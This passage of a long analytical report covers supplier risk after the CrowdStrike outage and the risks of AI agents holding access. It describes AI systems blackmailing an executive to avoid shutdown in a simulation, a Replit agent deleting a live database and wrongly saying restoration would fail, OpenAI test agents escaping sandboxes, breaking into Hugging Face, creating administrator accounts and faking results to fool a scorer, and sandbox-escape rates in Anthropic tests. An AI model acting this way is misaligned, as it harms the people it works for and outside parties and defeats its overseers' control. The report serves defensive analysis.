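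An organisation that mixes two products has to pay for both and train people to run them. Mixing protects against outages better than it protects secrets, because an intruder who wants to read files on a shared network may need a flaw in only one product. An organisation that runs many copies of one AI model faces a similar choice.

The SolarWinds attackers chose which of the exposed customers to attack, which kept the number of victims low. Nobody made such a choice in the CrowdStrike outage, and the faulty file crashed computers wherever the conditions for a crash were present. According to SC Media UK, Hans de Vries, chief operating officer of the EU's cybersecurity agency, called the outage "an interesting lesson for the bad guys" because a single mechanism had started all of it.

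### Sending updates out in stages

CrowdStrike added the missing checks within weeks and now tests every field with a non-wildcard value to address this particular mistake. Its root-cause analysis also concluded that the company should release every new rule in stages, which would limit the damage from mistakes nobody has anticipated.

CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a small test group first and, if nothing goes wrong, to successively larger groups. It waits at each stage to see how the computers behave, and withdraws the rule if they start to crash. Customers also have more say over where and when they receive new rules. A hospital, for example, can send them to its office computers before those in its operating theatres.

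Staging updates applies the idea behind least privilege to the supplier. The sensor keeps all its power over each computer, but a single update can no longer reach every computer before anyone has seen what it does. Giving customers some control also divides the supplier's power, much as separation of duties does.

SecurityWeek reported in June 2025 that Microsoft required members of its programme for security companies to release updates gradually, monitor the effects and test their incident response plans.

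Staged release leaves the last computers to receive a new rule exposed for longer to the attack it detects. CrowdStrike designed its rule files to respond quickly to new threats, so delay makes them less useful. A few hours' delay still seems acceptable for most rules, given the July 2024 outage, but a company may reasonably shorten the stages when an attack is already spreading.

Releasing updates in stages works best against failures that are quick and obvious. It probably would not have stopped the tampered Orion updates, which went out for about three months without crashing the first customers' computers or causing other problems that would have exposed them. The attack became public only in December 2020. To catch that kind of update, someone has to examine what the software contains and what it connects to, as well as whether the computer still works.

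### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft also set out to reduce how much of a security product has to run in the kernel. After meeting with security companies in September 2024, Microsoft promised to let their products operate "outside of kernel mode", according to SecurityWeek's *Post-CrowdStrike Fallout*. It announced a private preview for some of these companies in June 2025.

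The result, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, Windows monitors activity in the kernel and reports it to the security product, which runs in user mode like an ordinary program. The product assesses whether the activity looks dangerous and can have Windows block it. The first version covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of other system resources. If a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms meant to get the computer working again.

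Few customers will notice a difference before 2027. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release products that use the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon and Microsoft's own Defender are due in the first quarter of 2027, though Defender only as a preview. ESET's product is due that February, and products from SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI are due in the first half of the year.

The move will also be partial. Cimpanu (2026) says in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* that the updated products will rely on kernel drivers far less but will not give them up. Microsoft does not list network traffic among the areas for the first version, so a company like Sophos will probably still need its network drivers. Microsoft accepts that some other kinds of drivers will also have to stay, mainly for speed. It plans to isolate those drivers and restrict the memory they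 can use, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft finds a way to prevent the Blue Screen of Death*.

If Falcon's rule-reading code had been running in user mode in July 2024, the same mistake would probably have crashed the sensor but left Windows running. The computer would have lost some protection, but its owner could have kept working and downloaded the fix. In CIO Dive, Tony Anscombe of ESET, a CrowdStrike competitor, also thought the outage would have been much less severe.

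The change does less to limit deliberate harm. A product in user mode can still see what happens on the computer and block programs and files, so a hostile update could stop a hospital's software from running without crashing Windows. A mistake could do the same. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that a security product outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the computer down or apply the wrong rules.

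The platform also moves some of the risk to Microsoft, because every product that uses it depends on the same Microsoft code. A flaw in that code could affect customers of all eight companies at once. The change may still be worthwhile, because Windows computers have to trust Microsoft's kernel anyway and one shared component is easier to examine than eight companies' drivers.

### The security companies' objection

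Some security companies have worried that moving their products out of the kernel would make the products worse. Their first concern is visibility, because a product can only stop what it can detect. In 2024 CrowdStrike wrote that "significant work" remained before Windows could support a strong security product without a kernel driver.

The preview gave them some reason for concern. Elastic Security Labs' *Endpoint Protection & Security* reports that the preview software could notify a security product that a program was starting, but the researchers found no way for the product to block it. A warning alone may come too late. Microsoft says the version it released in November can block activity as well as report it. If that works as described, it answers much of the objection for the four areas the platform covers.

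The second concern is tampering. Intruders often try to disable the security software first, and a program in user mode is easier to interfere with than one in the kernel. According to Elastic Security Labs' *What's new in Elastic Defend*, ransomware gangs now routinely gain kernel-level access to shut down security products before they attack.

This evidence supports both sides. An intruder in the kernel has an advantage over a product that has moved out of it. But the gangs are already disabling products that have kernel drivers, so being there has not kept those products safe. Keeping intruders out of the kernel may be more effective, and having fewer and better drivers there should help. The objection to moving products out of the kernel is stronger for intruders who have taken over an administrator's account but have not reached the kernel, since a kernel driver may still be able to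 resist them.

Both sides have commercial interests. Security companies compete on how much they detect, and Microsoft sells a rival product while controlling the operating system they all depend on. Cimpanu says Microsoft involved the other companies in the design partly to avoid accusations of favouring Defender. Bitdefender, which took part from the first private preview, now describes the platform as an alternative foundation outside the kernel, while CrowdStrike describes it as a way to "augment" the kernel-level protection its customers already have. As long as Falcon keeps a driver in the kernel, a mistake in that driver can crash the computer.

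## AI agents that misused or exceeded their access

The CrowdStrike sensor crashed because it followed its code. An AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal, so it can harm the organisation that runs it even if nobody programmed the harmful step. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models would harm a fictional employer. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into a real company, and OpenAI let outside researchers read what the agents had written during the break-in.

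### Blackmail in a simulated office

Anthropic's experiment *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, stress-tested 16 models from several companies in simulated corporate environments (TechTalks, *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment*, 2025). In the best-known scenario, the model controls an email account at a fictional firm and has instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The firm's emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down that afternoon and that he is having an affair.

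The model's job is to read and send email, so it can blackmail the executive without further access. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Anthropic's researchers varied the conditions that might lead a model to act against the firm. In some runs the firm was about to replace the model, in others it had adopted a strategy that conflicted with the model's instructions, and in others both were true. Either condition alone was enough to make some models act against the firm. In a second scenario the model could leak confidential documents to a competitor, and models from every developer behaved like malicious insiders in at least some runs. When the researchers removed both conditions, the models behaved as they should. Explicitly forbidding the misbehavior made it less frequent but did not eliminate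 it.

Critics can fairly call the scenarios contrived. The damaging secret is in one of only a handful of emails, next to the news of the shutdown, and this placement seems to suggest using it. The model also has few other ways to save itself, whereas a real assistant could usually raise an objection with someone else and wait for an answer.

The researchers conceded most of this. They had deliberately left the models few options and knew of no such behaviour in real use, but they argued that similar situations would become more likely as companies gave more agents access to more information. That is reasonable, but 96% is still not an estimate of how often an agent would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The experiment is better evidence that models from many developers can choose to betray an employer, using only the access their job requires.

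It is also unclear whether the artificial setting raised or lowered the rates. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, but the two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways that could explain the gap.

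### The Replit agent and the live database

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-English requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an application with it. The agent then deleted his live database, which, according to SaaStr, held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

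Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and Replit gave him no way to enforce it. The agent could write to his live data because Replit's applications used the same database for development and the published product, which Lemkin had not realised.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on records that still existed.

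When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model writes such an explanation after being asked and may have no record of why it acted. SaaStr calls the agent's false claim about recovery a lie and an attempt at concealment, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, which would explain a wrong answer without any intent to deceive.

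Within three days, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify a live database. This restriction would have prevented the deletion no matter how badly the agent followed instructions.

The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. According to Replit, it can add and delete tables in the development database, and Replit's software applies those changes to the live one when the customer publishes. A customer who publishes without checking could therefore delete a live table because the agent deleted it in development. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent still has some authority over the live database even though it no longer has permission to change it.

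### What OpenAI's agents could do, and what they reached

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Each agent had instructions to use only the flaw it had been assigned.

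Two long accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems, wrote the latter with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table combines both accounts.

| | What OpenAI permitted | What the agents reached |
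|---|---|---|
| The internet | No direct access; software packages came through an internal store | The public internet |
| Other agents | No contact | A shared message board with about 1,200 participants |
| OpenAI's research systems | A sandbox (an isolated computing environment) for each agent | Administrator rights over the package store and, by 19 July, over a computing cluster |
| Hugging Face | Nothing | Control of programs on 41 production servers, production credentials, some private data and four private code repositories |
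| Other companies | Nothing | One customer's application at the cloud company Modal, and a user's account at a company OpenAI does not name |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found the message board. Those agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR attributes roughly 95% of the participants to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests so that it could measure what the models could do.

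The agents moved much faster than the human insiders in earlier cases. They went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about activity inside its own network, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

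The agents seem to have done Hugging Face far less harm than they could have. They copied private data and credentials and changed a private code repository, but Hugging Face never released the change. One of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". According to METR, another agent noticed that a stolen key would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do so because of the ethical risk, but it kept using its other stolen credentials.

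### The warnings before the attack

Agents in training had been misusing the package store since May. On 8 May one of them tried to reach the internet through the store because it could not finish a spreadsheet task without online files. Four days later another left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around the same time an internal team saw the messages and some of the forbidden internet use.

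On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. It continued until the traffic made the store unavailable on 4 July.

OpenAI then took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had built a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Those in charge of incident response did not know at the time what the message board meant, which suggests that the colleagues who had seen it never clearly explained it to them.

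Revocation failed partly because the new store had other flaws. The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board, and OpenAI thinks this probably made building one a more obvious idea to the model. Changing passwords doesn't remove what an agent has already learned, and the same is true of a dismissed employee.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI eventually deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

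OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training went on. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no control for setting one. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the record. The training software scored this as a success. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded some of its agents for expanding their access, which made similar behaviour more likely.

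### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI says they were looking online for solutions to the test, while METR says they mainly wanted to know how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the assigned flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

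Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They didn't use this method, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They then spent days looking for ways to disguise cheating or interfere with the scoring. Some thought records on Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked.

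They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not included that check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore unnecessary even for cheating.

METR looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Interest in the scorer appeared in 97 of them and was the main motive for about 60%. Interest in solutions or other agents' work appeared in 89 and was the main motive for about 30%. METR used an AI system to sort these motives and did not have time to check the results closely. Still, its account fits the order of events better than OpenAI's, because agents that already had the flags and were confident that their tasks were impossible had little use for a solution.

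METR's evidence has other limits. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Most of the transcripts were too long to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making mistakes and describing agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to invite investigators again affected some of their choices of wording. But OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, and I know of no comparable record of what a group of insiders was thinking while it broke the rules.

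### What the agents did about the rules

METR found in the transcripts that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and it found none that mistook the attack for part of the test. This is hard to reconcile with Fortune's early suggestion, in July, that the agents might not have considered what they did cheating.

Agents occasionally held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after a third objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. One reasoned that although the attack was out of scope, it should continue because its task was impossible and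 its peers were taking part.

No agent alerted a human. METR found that only three to six considered it, and some of those reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it. Jack Teixeira's colleagues also kept quiet, except for a few who reported part of what they saw.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked results, all of them apparently small experiments. The agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, and they showed little interest in hiding from people. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of faked results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless those transcripts came from different logs. Either way, an organisation should be wary of relying on records that an agent can alter.

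### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's agents left their test environments. Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR's account in The Decoder.

METR also cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as evidence that other companies' agents have built improvised message boards too. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

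These reports come mostly from organisations that run difficult tests and examine the results, so they can't show how often agents do this in ordinary use. But they make it unlikely that the Hugging Face attack came only from a quirk of OpenAI's research model.

### Access that an agent can enlarge

Restricting an agent's access limits the harm it can do only if the agent cannot expand that access. Replit could have prevented the deletion with a simple restriction, because its agent used a right that the company's software had given it and did not try to get around a barrier. OpenAI had already restricted its agents much more tightly. On paper they had less access than the clerk who pays suppliers, and a list of their permissions on 7 July would not have shown that Hugging Face was at risk.

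Some of the routes out existed because OpenAI had granted the agents slightly more access than the task needed. All the agents shared one package store, and each could write to it as well as fetch software from it. Other routes involved previously unknown flaws. The agents also used credentials that strangers had left exposed on the internet, including those of 14 Hugging Face users. An organisation cannot remove that sort of access by reviewing its own permissions.

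The agents also extended their reach by sharing what they found. When one of OpenAI's agents found a working credential, it posted the credential to the board, where hundreds of others could use it, whereas Snowden had to ask colleagues for their logins one at a time. An organisation that assesses each agent separately will therefore underestimate what they can reach together.

Access limits still blocked some of the agents' attempts. Hugging Face's systems stopped a GPT-5.6 Sol agent from using a stolen server credential to gain wider read access. OpenAI's network controls blocked another agent's first attempt to reach the internet, though the agent later got around them. OpenAI concludes that least privilege remains vital but that nobody should rely on any single control, which seems right.

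OpenAI stresses that its customers use models under different conditions. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems in ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold, though OpenAI measured this on its own products. These safeguards make an attack less likely, but an agent that does attack can still use the same flaws and exposed credentials.

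### Disloyalty, forbidden means and plain error

The clearest case of disloyalty, meaning working against an employer's interests for some other end, is in Anthropic's simulation. Some models blackmailed the executive even when their replacement would have pursued the same goal, so they were not doing it to carry out the firm's instructions. None of the real incidents described here shows an agent trying to hurt the company that ran it.

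OpenAI's agents mostly pursued an assigned goal by forbidden means. OpenAI had asked them to pass a test, and they tried to pass it by breaking into other people's computers. This counts as defection because they deliberately chose harmful actions that they recognised OpenAI had not authorised. A human equivalent is a salesman who bribes a customer to meet his target.

Some of what the agents did is hard to describe as just trying too hard to do what their employer asked. METR found agents that sacrificed their own chance of passing so that others could learn something about the scorer. A few that came across misconduct reported it to the message board, which they treated as the proper authority. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and the agents may simply have carried the habit into a place where it didn't belong, but some were still failing their own tasks to help their peers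 cheat.

The Replit deletion looks like plain error. The agent disobeyed a clear instruction, but nothing suggests that it destroyed the data to achieve anything.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a more worrying kind of insider, an agent that learned a subtly wrong goal in training. It behaves well in every test and misbehaves only after it is deployed. The survey concludes that no test before release can detect such an agent. That is true by definition, since an agent that failed a test would not count, so the conclusion doesn't tell us how common these agents are. The OpenAI agents misbehaved during the test itself, so they were not of this kind. The training records that OpenAI reviewed afterwards also contained earlier examples of the same behaviour.

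## The access that AI defenders are given

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using skills that defenders also need, because fixing a flaw requires finding it and often proving that an attacker could use it. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved organisations models with fewer restrictions on hacking than their public versions. Most of the published rules concern who may use these models, while how much of a network the models can read or change depends largely on the customer.

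### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan to release the model to the public, but gave access to companies such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). They could use it to search for flaws in their own and open-source software and to test their systems by attacking them. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

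Since October these models have come under a broader scheme with three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organisation carry out authorised attacks to test systems. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing are moving to this level.

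Organisations in the upper two tiers must confirm that they run background checks, control outgoing network traffic and use phishing-resistant logins. By default, Anthropic also requires that people be able to review its automated safety flags. It tells customers to treat each grant like any other privileged access and to give it only to staff who need it for their work.

These terms cover the people using the model in far more detail than the systems they connect it to. A bank with Defense Access might let the model read a folder of suspicious emails, or it might give the model an administrator's account.

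Claude Security, a product that scans code, gives the model much less access. Since August, customers have been able to run its scans on Mythos 5. The customer picks a code repository, and the model returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve every patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers cannot give Mythos their own instructions because the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer the model directly. The design mainly protects against malicious users, but it also restricts a disloyal model, which would have to hide its sabotage in a patch and get it past a reviewer.

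### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for hacking tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the company's models comply with advanced requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95% of them, against 2% for the general model under Blue. In November OpenAI introduced a successor. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained this model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

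Many customers use these models through Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. Codex has a full-access mode and an auto-review mode. In auto-review, an automatic check evaluates actions that need elevated permissions before the agent takes them, and can block those that risk serious destruction. In August OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers to switch to auto-review but did not require it. It also advised them to run security work away from sensitive production systems and the open internet.

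Two newer Daybreak products, Red Team and Defense Factory, divide the work of finding and fixing flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026), Red Team's agents read an application's source code, look for ways to attack it and confirm the flaws they find. These agents work in isolated environments, and a review step called Guardian controls which applications they can reach. Defense Factory's agents start from warnings from the customer's security tools. They trace each flaw through the code and write a fix, which engineers test before adding it to the product.

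*Daybreak*, OpenAI's overview of the programme, says that people review "consequential changes" and independently verify the fixes once they are in place. It doesn't say who decides which changes are consequential. If the agent decides, it could avoid review by treating a dangerous change as routine.

Other companies build these models into their own security products. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* reports more than 35 such products and services, and Anthropic says its partners' products help security teams sort through alerts and identify threats. This work is close to that of a human security analyst, who may have to act within minutes. Anthropic does not say in its description whether any of these products can disconnect a machine or suspend an account without a person's approval.

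Public bodies use the models too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

### Six powers a defender may hold

The table orders a defender's possible powers roughly by how much harm it could do to the organisation that granted them.

| Power | Defensive task that calls for it | Reachable harm |
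|---|---|---|
| Reading code and alerts | Finding flaws and noticing intruders | Leaked secrets and unfixed flaws, or an intrusion the defender doesn't report |
| Proposing fixes | Repairing flaws before attackers use them | A new flaw hidden in a patch that a reviewer approves |
| Isolating a machine or account | Stopping an intruder from spreading | An outage, or security staff locked out during an attack |
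| Changing systems across a network | Blocking a new attack everywhere at once | Every machine disabled or opened to an intruder |
| Holding root keys, backups or logs | Cancelling stolen credentials, restoring wiped machines, reconstructing an attack | Lasting control, permanent loss of data, or an attack without a record |
| Judging whether other AI systems are safe | Checking more AI activity than people can read | Approval of a dangerous model, with harm wherever the organisation then uses it |

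Claude Security and Defense Factory mostly need the first two powers. A defender with only these can still do great harm outside the organisation, because many others may run the same software. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying a CyberScoop report, says the model found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI reported them, and they have since been fixed. A disloyal defender could have withheld one and passed it to someone who wanted to break into Firefox users' computers.

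The risk from proposed fixes depends on how well people review them. Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with OpenAI on open-source software, studied more than 130 AI-assisted changes that projects had already accepted. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that the firm found 21 cases in which a change had broken something, usually a function of the program, but none in which it had broken a security protection. Both the firm's engineers and the projects' maintainers had missed these mistakes, even though nobody was trying to hide them. A model deliberately planting a flaw would presumably choose one that was harder to spot.

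The power to isolate machines from the network is modest if the defender can use it on only a few of them. Cutting off one laptop for an hour does little harm, and a technician can reverse it. A defender that can isolate any number of machines can shut down a hospital as thoroughly as the CrowdStrike update did.

Judging other AI systems comes last because the harm can spread furthest, although the judge may not need any passwords. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol this kind of role when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. People may then struggle to understand or verify the oversight. Where people independently check a sample of the judgements, the power to judge is much weaker and probably ranks below root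 keys.

### Why logs, backups and revocation are different

Suppose an AI defender at a hospital deletes the patient database at two in the morning. If other people control the backups, the logs and the defender's account, the staff can use the logs to find which account deleted the data, cancel that account, and restore the previous night's copy. The hospital loses a few hours of records.

If the defender also controls the backups, it can delete them first, and the hospital may never get the data back. If it controls the logs, it can make the deletion look like a disk failure or an outside attack, so the staff may leave the defender running and even ask it to investigate. Hanssen gained a similar advantage by reading files on the investigation to find him, but he couldn't alter the record of his own searches. If the defender controls credentials, it can create spare accounts, as OpenAI's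 agents did, and use them to get back in after the hospital cancels the account it knows about.

Most kinds of access, such as access to another hundred servers, let a defector do more damage before someone stops it. Control over logs, backups and revocation differs in kind because it makes the defector harder to stop and the damage harder to repair. A defender with modest access elsewhere could do a great deal of harm if nobody could detect or remove it.

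Defenders need some of this access. They have to read logs to find intruders and restore backups to recover from ransomware, but they don't have to erase logs or delete backups. The power to revoke accounts is harder to limit. A defender that can cancel a stolen administrator account can usually cancel an honest administrator's account too, because both are the same kind of account. Such a defender could keep its own access, without creating any new accounts, by locking out everyone able to remove it.

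### The case for wide access

Supporters of wide access first point to the speed of attacks. OpenAI expects attackers to use AI for fully autonomous attacks, and says in a separate announcement that attackers already move faster than many security teams can respond. The company has an interest in saying this because it sells a remedy, but its own agents did spread through Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours. An attack like that could start on a Friday evening and end before anyone at a small firm had read the first alert.

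Thirteen hours is still plenty of time for an on-call engineer to approve the isolation of one server. For a firm with such an engineer, the attack is a better argument for answering alerts promptly than for removing human approval. Many hospitals and local governments have no one available to give approval at night, so they have a stronger case for letting an AI defender act alone. That case would be stronger for everyone if attacks came to take minutes instead of hours.

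A defender also needs to see activity across many computers. An intruder who steals a password on one computer and uses it on another may do nothing that looks suspicious on either. A defender that can compare the two can detect the theft by noticing that the same employee is logged in from two countries. If a firm keeps its defender off the payroll server to keep salaries private, an intruder on that server is less likely to be caught.

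The models seem to find real problems when they are given enough material. ENISA and the EU's computer emergency team used models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects. According to OpenAI, maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws the models found and confirmed 95% of those assessed.

It is less clear that human approval is what delays repairs. According to Exame, the public tracker for Trail of Bits' work with OpenAI showed 1,995 findings on 25 October. The project had written 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 466. At most 213 patches were waiting for a maintainer's approval, because some may have been rejected, while 1,316 findings had no patch. Letting the AI install its own patches would have done little about those unpatched findings. Human experts also reproduce the findings and test the changes before a maintainer sees them, and the figures don't show how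 long those steps take.

Some defenders want fewer restrictions on the models themselves. According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch reported complaints that the limits on Daybreak Blue put security researchers at a disadvantage. Attackers can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so defenders may not have long to use their lead. This is a good argument for giving defenders capable models that seldom refuse, but it doesn't show that those models need administrator accounts.

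### The case against wide access

Nobody can yet verify that a model will stay loyal, and developers are fairly open about this in their reports. OpenAI says that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means pursuing goals the developers did not intend. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2, released in November, as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave it more than 1,800 tasks, most of which it could complete only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

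Some of that large improvement may come from the model recognising the test. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Claude Opus 4's results in the blackmail experiment raised the same doubt.

Claude Security customers began using Mythos 5, the model with the 39% rate, in August. The test was designed to provoke overstepping, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the model would overstep in ordinary work. Customers also did not have to rely only on the model staying within its limits, because in Claude Security it could suggest patches but not install them.

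OpenAI included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training and has added monitoring for rule-breaking. Both measures are sensible, but a model can learn to behave well in a copy of one incident and still fail in a situation that looks different.

Attackers also have reason to take over a defender with wide access. It has to read material that attackers have written, including malware and phishing emails, which exposes it to prompt injection. An intruder can put instructions into a login record by typing them as a username. Stolen logins are another danger, and both developers have tightened their rules on credentials. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access on 15 December.

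An AI defender also has valuable knowledge. It may know of hundreds of unfixed flaws, whereas Peter Williams had a handful of exploit components to sell. Daybreak's agents share a record of how the customer's systems connect, who is responsible for each part and what earlier investigations found. The record saves them from starting over each time, but it would be just as useful to an intruder. Cancelling the defender's account would not undo a leak, as with the exploits Williams sold.

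The arguments for giving AI defenders wide access justify some powers much better than others. The need to see everything supports broad reading rights, though these expose confidential information to the defender. The need to act quickly supports letting a defender isolate a few machines on its own, since a person can reverse a mistake later. Neither need justifies letting it erase logs or delete backups, because doing so doesn't stop an intruder.

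### What the national cyber agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. In its notice of the guidance, CISA (2026) says that agents' autonomy and connections to other systems bring risks, including privilege escalation, in which an agent gains rights it should not have. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance focuses on systems in which several agents work together, each with its own tools and permissions. More than two months later, a group of OpenAI's agents working together quickly expanded its access.

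TechInformed reports that the agencies tell organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies recommend starting agents on low-risk tasks and expanding their autonomy later. Bengio and colleagues also include least privilege among their ten principles for managing agents, along with human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent while it works.

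This advice is hard to apply to a defender, whose usual work involves sensitive data and critical systems. An organisation can start by having the defender recommend actions to an analyst and comparing its recommendations with what the analyst does. The comparison would show how often the defender makes mistakes, but it would be weaker evidence about whether it would defect, because a disloyal defender could give good advice until it had the access it wanted.

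## How least privilege is applied to AI agents

An AI defender may need administrator access at any moment, but it rarely needs all of that access for a single task. An organisation can therefore grant access for each task and revoke it afterwards. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published many systems for doing this. The systems differ in detail, but one small task shows how their main parts fit together.

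### One request from start to finish

Suppose a security analyst at a hospital sees a malware warning about a nurse's laptop and tells the AI defender to "contain the infected laptop". To do this, the defender has to use the hospital's software, which can cut any machine off from the network.

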